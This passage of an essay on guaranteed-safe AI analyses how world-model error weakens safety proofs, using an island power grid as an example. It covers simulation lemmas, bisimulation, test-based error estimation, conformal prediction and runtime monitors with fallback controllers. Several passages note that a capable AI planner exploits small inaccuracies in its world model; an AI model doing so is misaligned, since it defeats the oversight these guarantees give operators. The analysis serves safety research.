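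They also tested a common alternative, which fits a single error bound to all the measurements and applies it everywhere. When a simulated vehicle followed plans through unmeasured territory, the tube built from this bound contained its true path for 42% of the plans with 25 measurements, but only 4.5% with 400. The added measurements all came from the familiar corridor, so they narrowed the tube and made the model look more precise, but the model became less sound because they gave no information about the places where the plans went. ForeReach mostly declined to certify such plans and issued no false certificates for them when its limit was correct. Within the corridor, it certified 98% of the safe plans.

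The experiments covered only two simple simulated systems, and the theorem applies to certifiers that must be right in the worst case. Still, the theorem shows that a useful sound model needs knowledge from outside the data. For a power grid, some of that knowledge is available, because the inertia of the spinning generators and the largest possible gap between supply and demand together limit how fast the frequency can change. This fits Ammann's advice to use GS AI where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate. Nobody has a comparable limit for human psychology, so the critics' objection still holds there.

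### Every safety strategy assumes something about the world

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the objection that the world is too complex to model would apply to any approach to AI safety. Every approach relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody could model the world well enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably nobody could ensure it by other means.

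In their own example of testing, a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, and its developers may conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the roads will stay as they were during the test, but human drivers may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The assumption that the future will resemble the test is itself a crude world model that nobody has written down.

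This is a convincing defence of GS AI against testing. It doesn't show that GS AI's assumptions are more likely to be true, and Ammann claims only that it isn't clear they are more numerous or more contentious than those of other approaches. But it does mean that critics can't treat the lack of a crisp metric as a defect unique to GS AI.

A second argument in the paper is weaker. It holds that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and such a system would have to predict the world well. But a planner can choose plans that rely only on the parts of the world it understands, while a safety model has to cover every plan the planner might choose. The planner's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

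### Levels 0 to 5 as a metric

The nearest thing to an official scale for world models is the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, which has six levels:

- Level 0: There is no world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in the way developers built the AI system.
- Level 1: The world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: A machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
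- Level 3: The world model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. Machine learning may have helped to produce them.
- Level 4: The world models describe real phenomena, and somebody has formally verified that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: There is no world model, because the specification covers all possible worlds.

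The ranking assumes successful implementation, so a model's level doesn't show whether the model is sound. On the island, experts might audit and approve the line model with the 0.9% limit, which would put an unsound model at Level 3. A black-box simulator that happened to allow 2% would be sound but stay at Level 1.

The scale also does poorly on the other tests for a crisp metric. Its definitions are public, but two teams could disagree about when an audit is "full". Dalrymple and colleagues place world models written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how much auditing they receive. A team could therefore raise its model's level by hiring auditors, without changing the model. One system can also mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weak one of the people around it, so a single level may not describe either model accurately.

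Level 5 avoids world-model errors by using no world model, but few useful specifications hold in all possible worlds. The island's frequency limit doesn't, because in some possible worlds all the generators fail at once.

Level 4 is the exception, because a model only counts as Level 4 if it has been proved sound against the laws of physics. Omohundro defended using physics as the standard by citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics covers everything in everyday experience. A reader objected that engineers have no general way to get from those laws to the phenomena they care about, so they use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, and fill the gaps with measurements. Another reader thought the approximations were well understood, but reported that simulating even one oxygen nucleus directly from the theory of quarks seems far beyond today's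 supercomputers. A Level 4 model of a whole grid would need a long chain of verified approximations that nobody has built.

The July 2024 revision of the paper kept this ranking but added a footnote in which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is insufficient for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on the state of human cells, which researchers have to infer from observations because they cannot deduce it from physical laws.

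## How an error in the world model weakens the guarantee

Engineers can rarely be certain that a model of a real power line is sound, so they need to know how much an error in the model would weaken the guarantee. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that covers n steps and a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model, the system should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

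The footnote supports their reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that verification can account for uncertainty about the model, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. If this works, ε is a number that a research programme could try to reduce.

### From one step to ten thousand

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and at each later step with probability at least 1 − ε if it has been right so far. It is therefore right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As long as the model stays right, the real system does only what the proof covers, so it meets the specification.

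The chance of at least one error in n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε whatever has happened before. The errors don't have to be independent. A long-run error rate is weaker evidence. If we know only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most ε, the chance of at least one error in n steps could be as high as nε. The two bounds are almost equal when nε is small. When nε is 1 and n is large, the first is about 63% and the second is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

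The footnote assumes that the proof rules out every breach within the model. The island's proof allows a breach with probability δ, which is 0.1%. To combine the two risks, imagine the modelled grid and the real grid running side by side under the same controller, and staying identical for as long as the model is right. The real frequency can leave the band only if the modelled frequency also leaves it or if the two runs have already separated. The first has probability at most δ and the second at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

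real failure probability ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the island's window of 10,000 one-second steps, this gives:

| Per-step error ε | Average time between errors at this rate | Chance of a model error within the window | Bound on real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 28 hours | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12 days | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 116 days | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A model that is right 99.99% of the time leaves the islanders with almost no guarantee. Even a model that errs once in four months doubles the failure rate they have to allow for, from about three windows a year to about six. That model would also be of little use for a longer guarantee, because over a year of one-second steps it has about a 96% chance of making at least one error.

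These figures depend on step length. A team that models the island minute by minute has sixty times fewer steps than one that models it second by second, so the same ε gives it a much stronger guarantee. A funder would have to fix the step length, or convert every ε to a rate per hour, before comparing teams.

The bound is also pessimistic because it counts every model error as a breach, even a harmless one such as predicting 50.01 hertz when the actual frequency is 50.02. The real failure rate could be far below the bound, and how far depends partly on what counts as an error.

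### What it means for a probability to be wrong

Suppose the model gives a power line a 0.9% chance of tripping in the next hour, and the true chance is 1%. Whether or not the line trips, nobody can tell from that hour alone that the model was wrong. The error is in the probabilities, so ε has to measure a distance between probability distributions.

The usual choice is total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event A:

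d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

With a finite list of outcomes, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the line, the two distributions differ by 0.1 percentage points on both "trips" and "keeps working", so the distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1%.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) connects this distance to the footnote. The overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus the total variation distance. For the line, it is 0.9% + 99% = 99.9%. We can therefore drive the model and the real line with a single random draw that gives both the same outcome 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% is the chance that the model is "wrong" at that step. Lobel and Parr prove that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of it remains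 after t steps.

This makes it possible to correct the bound from the previous section's unsound line model. That model allowed at most a 0.9% hourly chance of a trip and gave a bound of 8.64% for ten hours, when the true figure was 9.56%. Its ε is 0.1%, which adds 1.00 percentage points over ten steps. The corrected bound is 9.64%, which is valid and much tighter than the 18.3% from the sound model with a 2% limit. However, the modeller has to know that her figure is within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, in which case she could have set the limit at 1% from the start.

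The same reasoning extends to GS AI models that allow a set of distributions at each step. For these models, ε is the distance from the true distribution to the nearest one in the set. If the model is sound, the set contains the true distribution and ε is zero. So ε measures how far the model falls short of soundness, but the model's tightness needs a separate score.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved a related result, the Simulation Lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The lemma applies when, for every state and action, the model's expected reward and transition probabilities are each within α of their true values. If α is small enough, a policy earns nearly the same total reward in the model as in reality.

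They gave the required α only up to a constant factor. The required α shrinks with the square of the permitted difference in total reward, so halving that difference means cutting α to about a quarter. It must also shrink as the number of states or steps grows.

Later versions have exact constants. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward t steps ahead count for γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The most that any policy can earn is then 1/(1 − γ). Let ε_R be the largest error in expected reward and ε the largest total variation distance between true and modelled transitions. If V is the policy's true value and V̂ its value in the model, the standard lemma is

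|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr write it with the full sum of absolute differences, which is 2ε, so their formula has an extra 2 in the denominator. Two teams using different conventions would report scores that differ by a factor of two for the same model.

They also show that the standard bound is too loose when errors are large. Its usual proof assumes that the model can misplace a further ε of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. By tracking the overlap instead, they get

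|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With γ = 0.9999, a policy can earn at most 10,000. If the rewards are exactly right and ε is 10⁻³, the standard lemma bounds the difference at about 99,990, roughly ten times that maximum, while the new bound is about 9,091. At ε = 10⁻⁷, both bounds are about 10, or 0.1% of the maximum, which matches the last row of the island's table.

Nobody can tighten the new bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a pair of systems that reaches it exactly. In the first, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the second, the same state gives a reward of 1 − ε_R and has probability ε at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward.

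*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard bound grows with the square of the horizon, and that some researchers therefore limit simulated runs to fewer than about ten steps. The bound grows this fast partly because of the quantity it applies to. The expected number of seconds outside the band can grow with the length of the window, so a model error can change it by up to about εn²/2 over n steps. For the island at ε = 10⁻⁷, that is 5 seconds in 10,000. The chance of ever leaving the band, however, can't exceed 1, and a model error changes it by at most about nε.

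### Comparing systems with different states

The simulation lemma compares two systems with the same states, but a readable model of the island has far fewer states than the island. To compare systems with different states, researchers in verification and control theory use a relation that links each state of one system to similar states of the other.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, use a relation called an ε-bisimulation. Linked states have to carry the same labels, such as "inside the band" or "outside". If one state moves into some set of states with probability p, any state linked to it has to move into the states linked to that set with probability at least p − ε. Bian and Abate prove that the sequences of labels which the two systems produce over k steps then differ by at most

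1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

in total variation. This is the footnote's formula again, but the two systems no longer need the same states. It applies to any property that depends only on the labels over those k steps, including the island's requirement about leaving the band. They also construct an example that reaches the bound exactly.

They tested the method on a small weather model in which the chance of rain depends on yesterday's rain and on humidity, which varies continuously. They divided humidity into 1,000 bands and calculated the chance of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The simplified model gave 0.3654, with an error they put at no more than 0.003. The exact answer is 0.3658.

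Their distance also determines how reliably an expert could tell the model from the real system. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the two and shows the expert one log of labels from whichever was chosen. If the distance over a log of that length is d, the best possible expert identifies the source with probability ½ + d/2. At ε = 10⁻⁷ on the island, even an expert who knew both systems perfectly would be right at most 50.05% of the time.

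The guarantee depends on the exact definition of the relation. Earlier papers used a similar relation that compared the probabilities of fewer sets of states. Bian and Abate found that, for any ε above zero, two states can pass this weaker test even though one is certain to reach a target within two steps and the other never reaches it. This can happen because the test allows a long chain of states, each slightly different from the next, to link two states that have nothing in common. A programme that adopted the weaker test could therefore report a tiny ε without having a guarantee.

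The stronger definition can instead overstate the difference between two systems. Bian and Abate give two states that always produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities, but are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below ½. A large ε therefore does not prove that a model is dangerous. Calculating the best relation is also slow, because the time can grow as fast as the seventh power of the number of states, and it requires a mathematical description of both systems. Engineers can compare a coarse model of the grid with a finer one, but not with the grid itself, because they have no such description of it.

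Total variation has another weakness when quantities vary continuously. If the model predicts exactly 50.010 hertz and the frequency is always 50.011, the distance is 1, the maximum, even though the prediction is nearly perfect. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) therefore allows the outputs of linked states to differ by a set tolerance, and the link to break with a small probability at each step. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) uses the same kind of relation to design controllers. On the island, the engineers might allow a tolerance of 0.02 hertz. The verifier would then have to prove that the modelled frequency stays between 49.52 and 50.48, and ε would count only disagreements larger than the tolerance.

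Bisimulation metrics combine the errors in transitions and rewards into one distance, which can also compare systems whose states are entirely different. Lobel and Parr trace these metrics to work by Ferns and colleagues in 2004.

### Worst-case error and average error

The bounds above need ε to hold at every state and action, or at least at those the controller can reach. A test set gives an average error instead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that the maximum error over all states and actions is hard to achieve or assess in practice.

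For the power line that trips in storms, a model that puts the chance of a trip at 1% in every hour is almost exactly right on average, but its total variation distance from the truth is 0.6 points in calm hours and 29 points in stormy ones. The average over all hours is about 1.2 points. For a ten-hour storm, using that average in the formula adds 11 points to the model's 9.6%, giving a bound of about 21% when the true chance of a trip is 97%. Using the worst-case distance instead adds 97 points, which makes the bound valid but useless because it exceeds 100%.

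The controller doesn't cause storms, but it does decide how far to run down the battery. Suppose the model is always wrong when the battery is cold and nearly empty, and exactly right the rest of the time. During the tests, the old controller spent one second in ten million in that state, so the average error was 10⁻⁷. The islanders might conclude that model error adds only 0.1% to their risk over 10,000 seconds. If the new AI controller spends 1% of its time with the battery cold and nearly empty, the average error rises to 10⁻², and the model will almost certainly be wrong at some point in that period.

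In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) describe this effect with a coverage constant κ. κ is the smallest number for which no policy under consideration visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as that pair appears in the test data. The average error under any of those policies is then at most κ times the average error in the data. In the battery example, κ is at least 100,000. If a policy can reach a state that is absent from the data, no finite κ exists and the guarantee is void.

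κ is likely to be large when the AI system is capable, because, as Dann and colleagues write, a powerful optimiser will inevitably find and exploit small inaccuracies in a simulator. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* likewise warns that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

If the engineers have a particular controller in mind, they don't need the worst-case error over all states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma that uses the average total variation distance over the states and actions that the controller visits inside the model. Engineers can identify these by simulation, without risking the real grid. They still have to know how wrong the model is there, and they have to repeat the work whenever someone retrains the controller. A score for the world model alone has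 to cover every controller that people might later use with it, so it has to use the worst-case error.

Kearns and Singh's learning algorithm avoids having to model every state accurately. It treats a state as "known" once it has tried every action there often enough, and replaces all other states with a single state that it can never leave. A GS AI modeller could label this state unsafe. The proof would then also bound the chance that the controller enters unfamiliar conditions, and the model would have to be accurate only in the known states. The islanders would have to forbid any controller that often runs the battery flat in winter, at least until someone had studied what happens when the battery is flat.

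Dann and colleagues instead search for the states where the model is worst. They train an adversary whose reward is the model's error at each step, and collect new data wherever the adversary goes. They prove that the model's error in estimating any policy's value is at most a constant times the highest total reward such an adversary could earn. In continuous control experiments, this approach reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. However, the adversary has to act in the real environment, which on the island would mean steering the grid towards a blackout.

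### Recent results on carrying a guarantee across

Several recent papers try to extend a guarantee from a model to the system it describes. Most subtract an allowance for mismatch from the guarantee proved in the model, but they differ in how they obtain that allowance.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. They train its flight policy on a simplified model in which the aircraft tilts immediately to whatever angle the policy commands. In the full system, a second controller has to bring the aircraft to that angle, and this takes time. If the policy is safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, it is safe in the full system with probability at least

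1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the initial error in the tilt, and α is the fraction of any tilt error that remains after one step. D is the upper limit on the total change in the commanded angle over the flight, and β is how much tilt error each unit of change adds. L converts tilt error into total variation distance. With L = 0.001, e₀ = 0, β = 1 and D = 5, improving the second controller so that α falls from 0.9 to 0.5 strengthens the guarantee by reducing the deduction from 5 percentage points to 1.

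This theorem derives ε from engineering quantities instead of assuming its value. The deduction also depends on how much the aircraft manoeuvres, so it need not be large for a long, steady flight. But Rabiei and colleagues assume that the simplified model would be exactly right if the aircraft always held the commanded tilt. An unexpected gust or a damaged rotor could break that assumption, and the formula doesn't account for either.

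*SPiDR* (2025) deals with transfer from simulators to real robots. It bounds, with high probability, the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real dynamics. The main term is based on how much a range of simulated predictions disagree, which engineers can calculate. Another term covers mismatch that can't be removed. If every simulator on the island leaves out the effect of cold on the battery, their predictions may agree closely and all be wrong.

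*D-World* (2026) separates the same two sources of error for a robot with a digital twin, a simulation of that particular machine. The first is uncertainty about the twin's parameters, such as friction, which engineers describe with a range of values. The second is the error that would remain even with the best values in that range. If this remaining error changes each safety margin by at most some fixed amount, and the robot meets every requirement in the twin by more than that amount, it also meets them in reality. This result assumes that the parameter values which pass form a convex set, meaning a region with no holes or dents, and the simulator does not guarantee this. The engineers must also obtain the limit on the remaining error separately, as users of Huang and colleagues' ForeReach method must do for the limit it requires.

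*When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a robot's safety filter during operation, using estimates of its world model's recent errors. The method made robots safer than existing methods did, in simulation and on hardware. The paper acknowledges that the method gives no formal guarantee, because it responds to errors only as they appear.

The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that there is no well-defined quantity to measure. For a fixed horizon and step length, ε is the largest distance, over all states and actions the controller can reach, between what the world will do next and the nearest behavior the model allows. Any upper limit on ε gives a limit on the real failure rate. Defining ε requires labels that apply to both model and world, an agreed tolerance for continuous quantities, and a description of the current state that includes everything relevant, such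 as whether there is a storm. Engineers can come fairly close to meeting these requirements for an electrical grid, but nobody has an agreed list of states or labels for human psychology, so ε is not yet defined there.

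## Whether the error can be estimated from tests and from operation

The islanders would like evidence that ε is at most 10⁻⁷, so that model error adds no more than 0.1% to their risk in each window of 10,000 seconds. The obvious test is to compare the model with the real grid once a second and count the errors. If the steps are independent and each has probability p of an error, the chance of N steps without one is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

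p ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, a doctor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 500.

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence, the island needs 30 million error-free steps, which take 347 days at one a second. For 99% confidence, it needs 46 million steps, or 533 days. A single error raises the requirement at 95% confidence to about 47 million steps, or 549 days. Even a model with a true error rate of 10⁻⁸, ten times better than required, has about a one-in-four chance of making an error within the 347 days and failing the test.

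Testing the whole system directly would take just as long, so the world model saves no testing time by itself. To show that the frequency leaves the band in at most 0.1% of windows, the islanders need 3,000 windows without an excursion, which is again 30 million seconds. But engineers can test the world model on readings taken before they connect the AI controller, when the model's mistakes can't hurt anyone, and they may be able to reuse some of those readings for the next controller.

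Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did similar arithmetic for aircraft at NASA's Langley Research Center. If a system is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, testers should expect to wait over a million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies at once. Repairing the software during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. For one program, their extrapolation implied removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The island's target of roughly one failure in 2,800 hours is far more modest, but still takes a year to test. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

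### Thirty million seconds are not thirty million trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials. But if the model is wrong during storms, it may be wrong for ten hours in a row. If no storm occurs during the test, thousands of calm seconds add almost no evidence beyond the first. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many separate spells of weather the test contains. The table shows what we can conclude from 347 error-free days if the conditions that cause errors come in spells of various lengths.

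| How long conditions last | Independent trials in 347 days | 95% upper limit on the share of bad spells |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 30 million | 0.00001% |
| Ten hours | 833 | 0.36% |
| One day | 347 | 0.86% |
| A whole winter | 1 | 95% |

With ten-hour spells, the chance that a window overlaps a bad spell could be nearly 0.5%, about five times what the islanders wanted to allow for model error. If conditions last a whole winter, the test provides almost no evidence, because it covers only one winter. Running the test on ten islands at once wouldn't help if they all have the same weather.

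### What a single reading can refute

The count also works only if engineers can tell when the model is wrong. This is easy when the model sets a hard limit. If it rules out demand rising by more than two megawatts a second and demand rises by three, the model is wrong. But a single hour of records can't show that a probability is wrong, such as the line model's 0.9% when the true figure is 1%. To distinguish the two, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the difference, engineers need about 57,000 hours of records, or six and a half years. If the probabilities differed by only 10⁻⁷, engineers would need roughly 190,000 years of trials at one a second.

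A model that allows a set of distributions is even harder to refute, because an observation refutes it outright only if every distribution in the set rules that observation out. Suppose a model allows any hourly trip probability from 0 to 2% and lets the probability change from hour to hour. Only a probability of exactly zero rules out a trip, so observing one doesn't refute the model outright.

Statisticians can still accumulate evidence against the model by placing hypothetical bets at the odds it implies. A 2% chance of a trip, for example, implies odds of 49 to 1. If the model is sound, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 1,000 is at most 0.1%. A thousandfold gain is therefore strong evidence that the model is unsound. This test doesn't require the hours to be independent, and two teams that fix the betting strategy in advance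 will get the same result from the same records.

This betting test can be slow. Suppose the true probability of a trip during a storm is 30% an hour. A gambler who knew that figure and bet from the start of the storm would typically need about twelve hours to reach the thousandfold gain. By then the line would probably have tripped three or four times, so the islanders would learn that the model understates the danger mainly by experiencing the trips.

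### New conditions and new controllers

Even a perfect test record applies only to the conditions tested. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes learning that poor visibility is associated with more collisions from knowing how worsening visibility affects safety. The effect on safety is a causal question, which correlations in the records may not be enough to answer. Zou argues that a vehicle validated under particular conditions has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold.

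An AI controller changes the conditions it operates in. In the earlier example of the cold, nearly empty battery, the new controller entered the troublesome state 100,000 times as often as the old one. With a ratio that large, 30 million error-free readings under the old controller show only that the average error under the new one is below about 1%, which 300 error-free readings under the new controller would also show.

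Selection makes the error harder to estimate. Suppose a team tries 1,000 world models against the same record and submits one that made no errors. Some bad models will have passed by luck, so to keep 95% confidence the team has to raise its bound on the error rate from 3/N to about 10/N, and reaching the original bound then takes over three years of testing. An AI system that searches the model for profitable plans also selects, and it often picks plans that rely on the model's mistakes. A funder can limit the selection of lucky models by keeping some readings secret, but dealing with the AI system's selection of plans requires new readings from the places where its plans would lead.

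### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling is a way to study rare events without waiting for them. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, then reduce the weight of each result accordingly. If ordinary conditions follow a distribution p and the simulations follow q, the estimated failure rate from N runs is

(1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

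Suppose the frequency leaves the band only when an interconnector trips while inertia is low. This combination occurs in one window in 100,000, and the frequency leaves the band in one in five of those windows. The true failure rate is then two per million windows. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million windows to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10%. If every run starts with the dangerous combination and the engineers divide the result by 100,000, about 400 runs are enough.

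This greatly reduces the testing needed, but the engineers have to supply the figure of one in 100,000, and the simulator has to respond to the trip as the real grid would. If they overlooked the effect of low inertia, their estimate could be very precise but wrong. Importance sampling inside the world model measures how often the controller fails in the model, which the verifier may already have bounded. To learn about the model's own error, somebody has to stage the dangerous conditions in reality.

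The error in some assumptions is easy to estimate from tests. The engineers could cool the battery, run it nearly flat and demand power from it 300 times, which would take 25 hours at five minutes a trial. If it always responds within a fifth of a second, and the trials are independent, they can be 95% confident that it would take longer in fewer than 1% of such trials. But somebody must first suspect that cold is a problem, and some other assumptions can't be tested this way because nobody can stage 300 blackouts or epidemics.

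Testing also takes less time when a system can run faster than real time, as programs sometimes can but a power grid can't. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to reach their 10⁻⁹ target if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years.

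### Searching for the worst case

Testers can search for dangerous conditions instead of sampling them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes such a search on lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the search wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate unusual inputs and detect crashes, for about 19 hours.

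In 105.8 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. They also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. A 156-byte file triggered the overflow.

Applying the rule of three to the 105.8 million runs does not show that the verified code fails less than once in 35 million uses, because the fuzzers chose inputs to explore the program rather than to sample ordinary use. A clean result shows only that this search found nothing with this much effort, and a more capable searcher might find an error. Still, a funder could fix the searcher and the budget in advance and compare models by the worst error found. Dann and colleagues' adversary, which is rewarded for the model's errors, is a version of this for physical dynamics.

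### Conformance testing

Conformance testing gives the model and the real system the same inputs and checks whether the model allows each real output. It works very well when the real system is a program. The developers of Cedar, a language for writing access rules, keep a model in Lean that is about a tenth the size of the working code. Every night they run about 100 million random tests comparing the two, and the model and the code each take only a few microseconds per test. They release a version only if the model, proofs and tests are all up to date.

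At one comparison a second, the island would need over three years to make as many comparisons as Cedar's developers make in a night. Its engineers also can't choose the weather, so they can't generate inputs at random from everything the model covers. But they can record a month of demand and battery commands, feed these into the model and check whether the recorded frequency stays within the model's limits. Physical measurements need a tolerance in time as well as in value, because a battery that responds a tenth of a second late may otherwise look wrong at every reading.

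A conformance test shows that a model is unsound whenever an observation falls outside the range the model allows. Passing the test doesn't prove soundness, and it doesn't show tightness either, because a model that allows everything always passes. The test therefore fits the rule of judging soundness first and tightness second, with the pass rate as limited evidence of soundness.

### Conformal prediction

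Engineers often want to know how large the gap between simulator and reality could be, and conformal prediction gives a limit without assuming anything about how either works. For each of n past windows, let the score sᵢ be the largest gap between the predicted and actual frequency. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The gap in the next window is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 windows and α at 10%, q is the 90th smallest gap, and collecting the data takes less than twelve days. The verifier can use q by proving that the modelled frequency stays at least that far inside the band. If q is 0.02 hertz, the real failure probability is at most δ + α, where δ is the risk that the proof allows.

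The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the past windows and the next one would be equally likely in any order. This is slightly weaker than independence, but a change of season or controller breaks it. If the distribution of windows shifts by a total variation distance d, which the engineers usually don't know, the guarantee can fall from 1 − α to 1 − α − d. For example, a shift of 0.05 can lower a 99.9% guarantee to 94.9%.

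Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data when α is small. To make α 0.1%, the engineers need at least 999 windows, or 116 days, and with that minimum q is the largest gap they saw. This is faster than the 347 days needed for the rule of three only because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the records that the engineers might have collected, while the rule of three gives 95% confidence based on the particular record they have. The guarantee also averages over calm and stormy windows, so q may be far too small in a storm.

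In Huang and colleagues' vehicle experiment, extra measurements made a single error bound narrower but less sound, so a funder who saw only the bound's width would have recorded progress.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Since testing before deployment can't fully determine the error, proponents also rely on monitoring during operation. Ammann and others propose a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming observations with what the world model allows. When an observation falls outside that range, the system switches to a fallback, usually a simpler and more conservative controller. On the island, the fallback might be a fixed rule that feeds in more power the further the frequency falls.

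Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which its developers trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which they approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, though nobody had proved a bound on the error. A monitor could detect when real bounces differ from the approximation and switch to a backup.

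She also describes an arrangement called black-box simplex, in which the verifier shows only that, over the next two or more steps, the system will stay in states from which the baseline controller can bring it back to safety. If the advanced controller is about to move the system out of those states, the baseline controller takes over. The verifier doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is safe for the whole period, which helps because proofs over a few steps are much easier than proofs over 10,000.

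Dividing a period into short proofs doesn't by itself reduce the total risk from model error. If ε is 10⁻⁶, a model error has only a 0.01% chance of invalidating a proof that covers 100 steps. But the islanders need a hundred such proofs to cover one window, which brings the combined chance back to about 1%. Shorter proofs help only if the engineers or the monitor can detect a bad assumption between one proof and the next.

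Monitors also produce data, and the simplest measure is the rate at which observations violate the model's claims. A year of operation gives 31.5 million readings under the controller in use, so the engineers no longer have to guess how well old data cover its behaviour. Violations may be much more common than accidents. If demand changes faster than the model's limit ten times a year and causes a blackout once a decade, the engineers can learn that the limit is wrong long before the blackout. A team could lower the violation rate by loosening the limits, so a funder should report the rate together with the model's tightness.

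Missed violations don't appear in the monitor's log, so engineers can estimate how often it misses them by planting known discrepancies, such as altered sensor readings or a battery made to respond late, and counting how many it catches. If it catches all of 300 planted faults, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. They can use the same trials to measure detection delay, the time from the start of a fault until the fallback has control. Making the monitor more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. At one reading per second, one false alarm per million readings means about 32 unnecessary switches to the fallback a year.

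These measurements can improve the bound on real failure. If the proof also covers the fallback, then

real failure probability ≤ δ + P(model error) × P(no rescue | model error).

At ε = 10⁻⁶, the chance of a model error within the window is about 1%. If the monitor and fallback fail to rescue the system in 5% of those cases, the total is 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.15%, compared with 1.1% without them. The 5% must be the failure rate when the model is wrong. Engineers can't use the monitor's failure rate on an ordinary day and assume it is independent of the model's errors. A cold night, for example, might both slow the battery and disable a sensor. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that, when software must be extremely reliable, experiments can't justify assuming that redundant, separately written versions fail independently.

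### If the guarantee is real, why monitor it?

Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but added that it would be entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

This is right about an unconditional guarantee, but the guarantee in Definition 3.1 is conditional on the world model, and the monitor checks part of that condition. Boilers have relief valves even when an engineer has calculated that the walls are strong enough, because the calculation assumes that the water supply and the burner work as designed. The proof covers behaviour that hasn't happened yet, while the monitor can only check observations that have already arrived.

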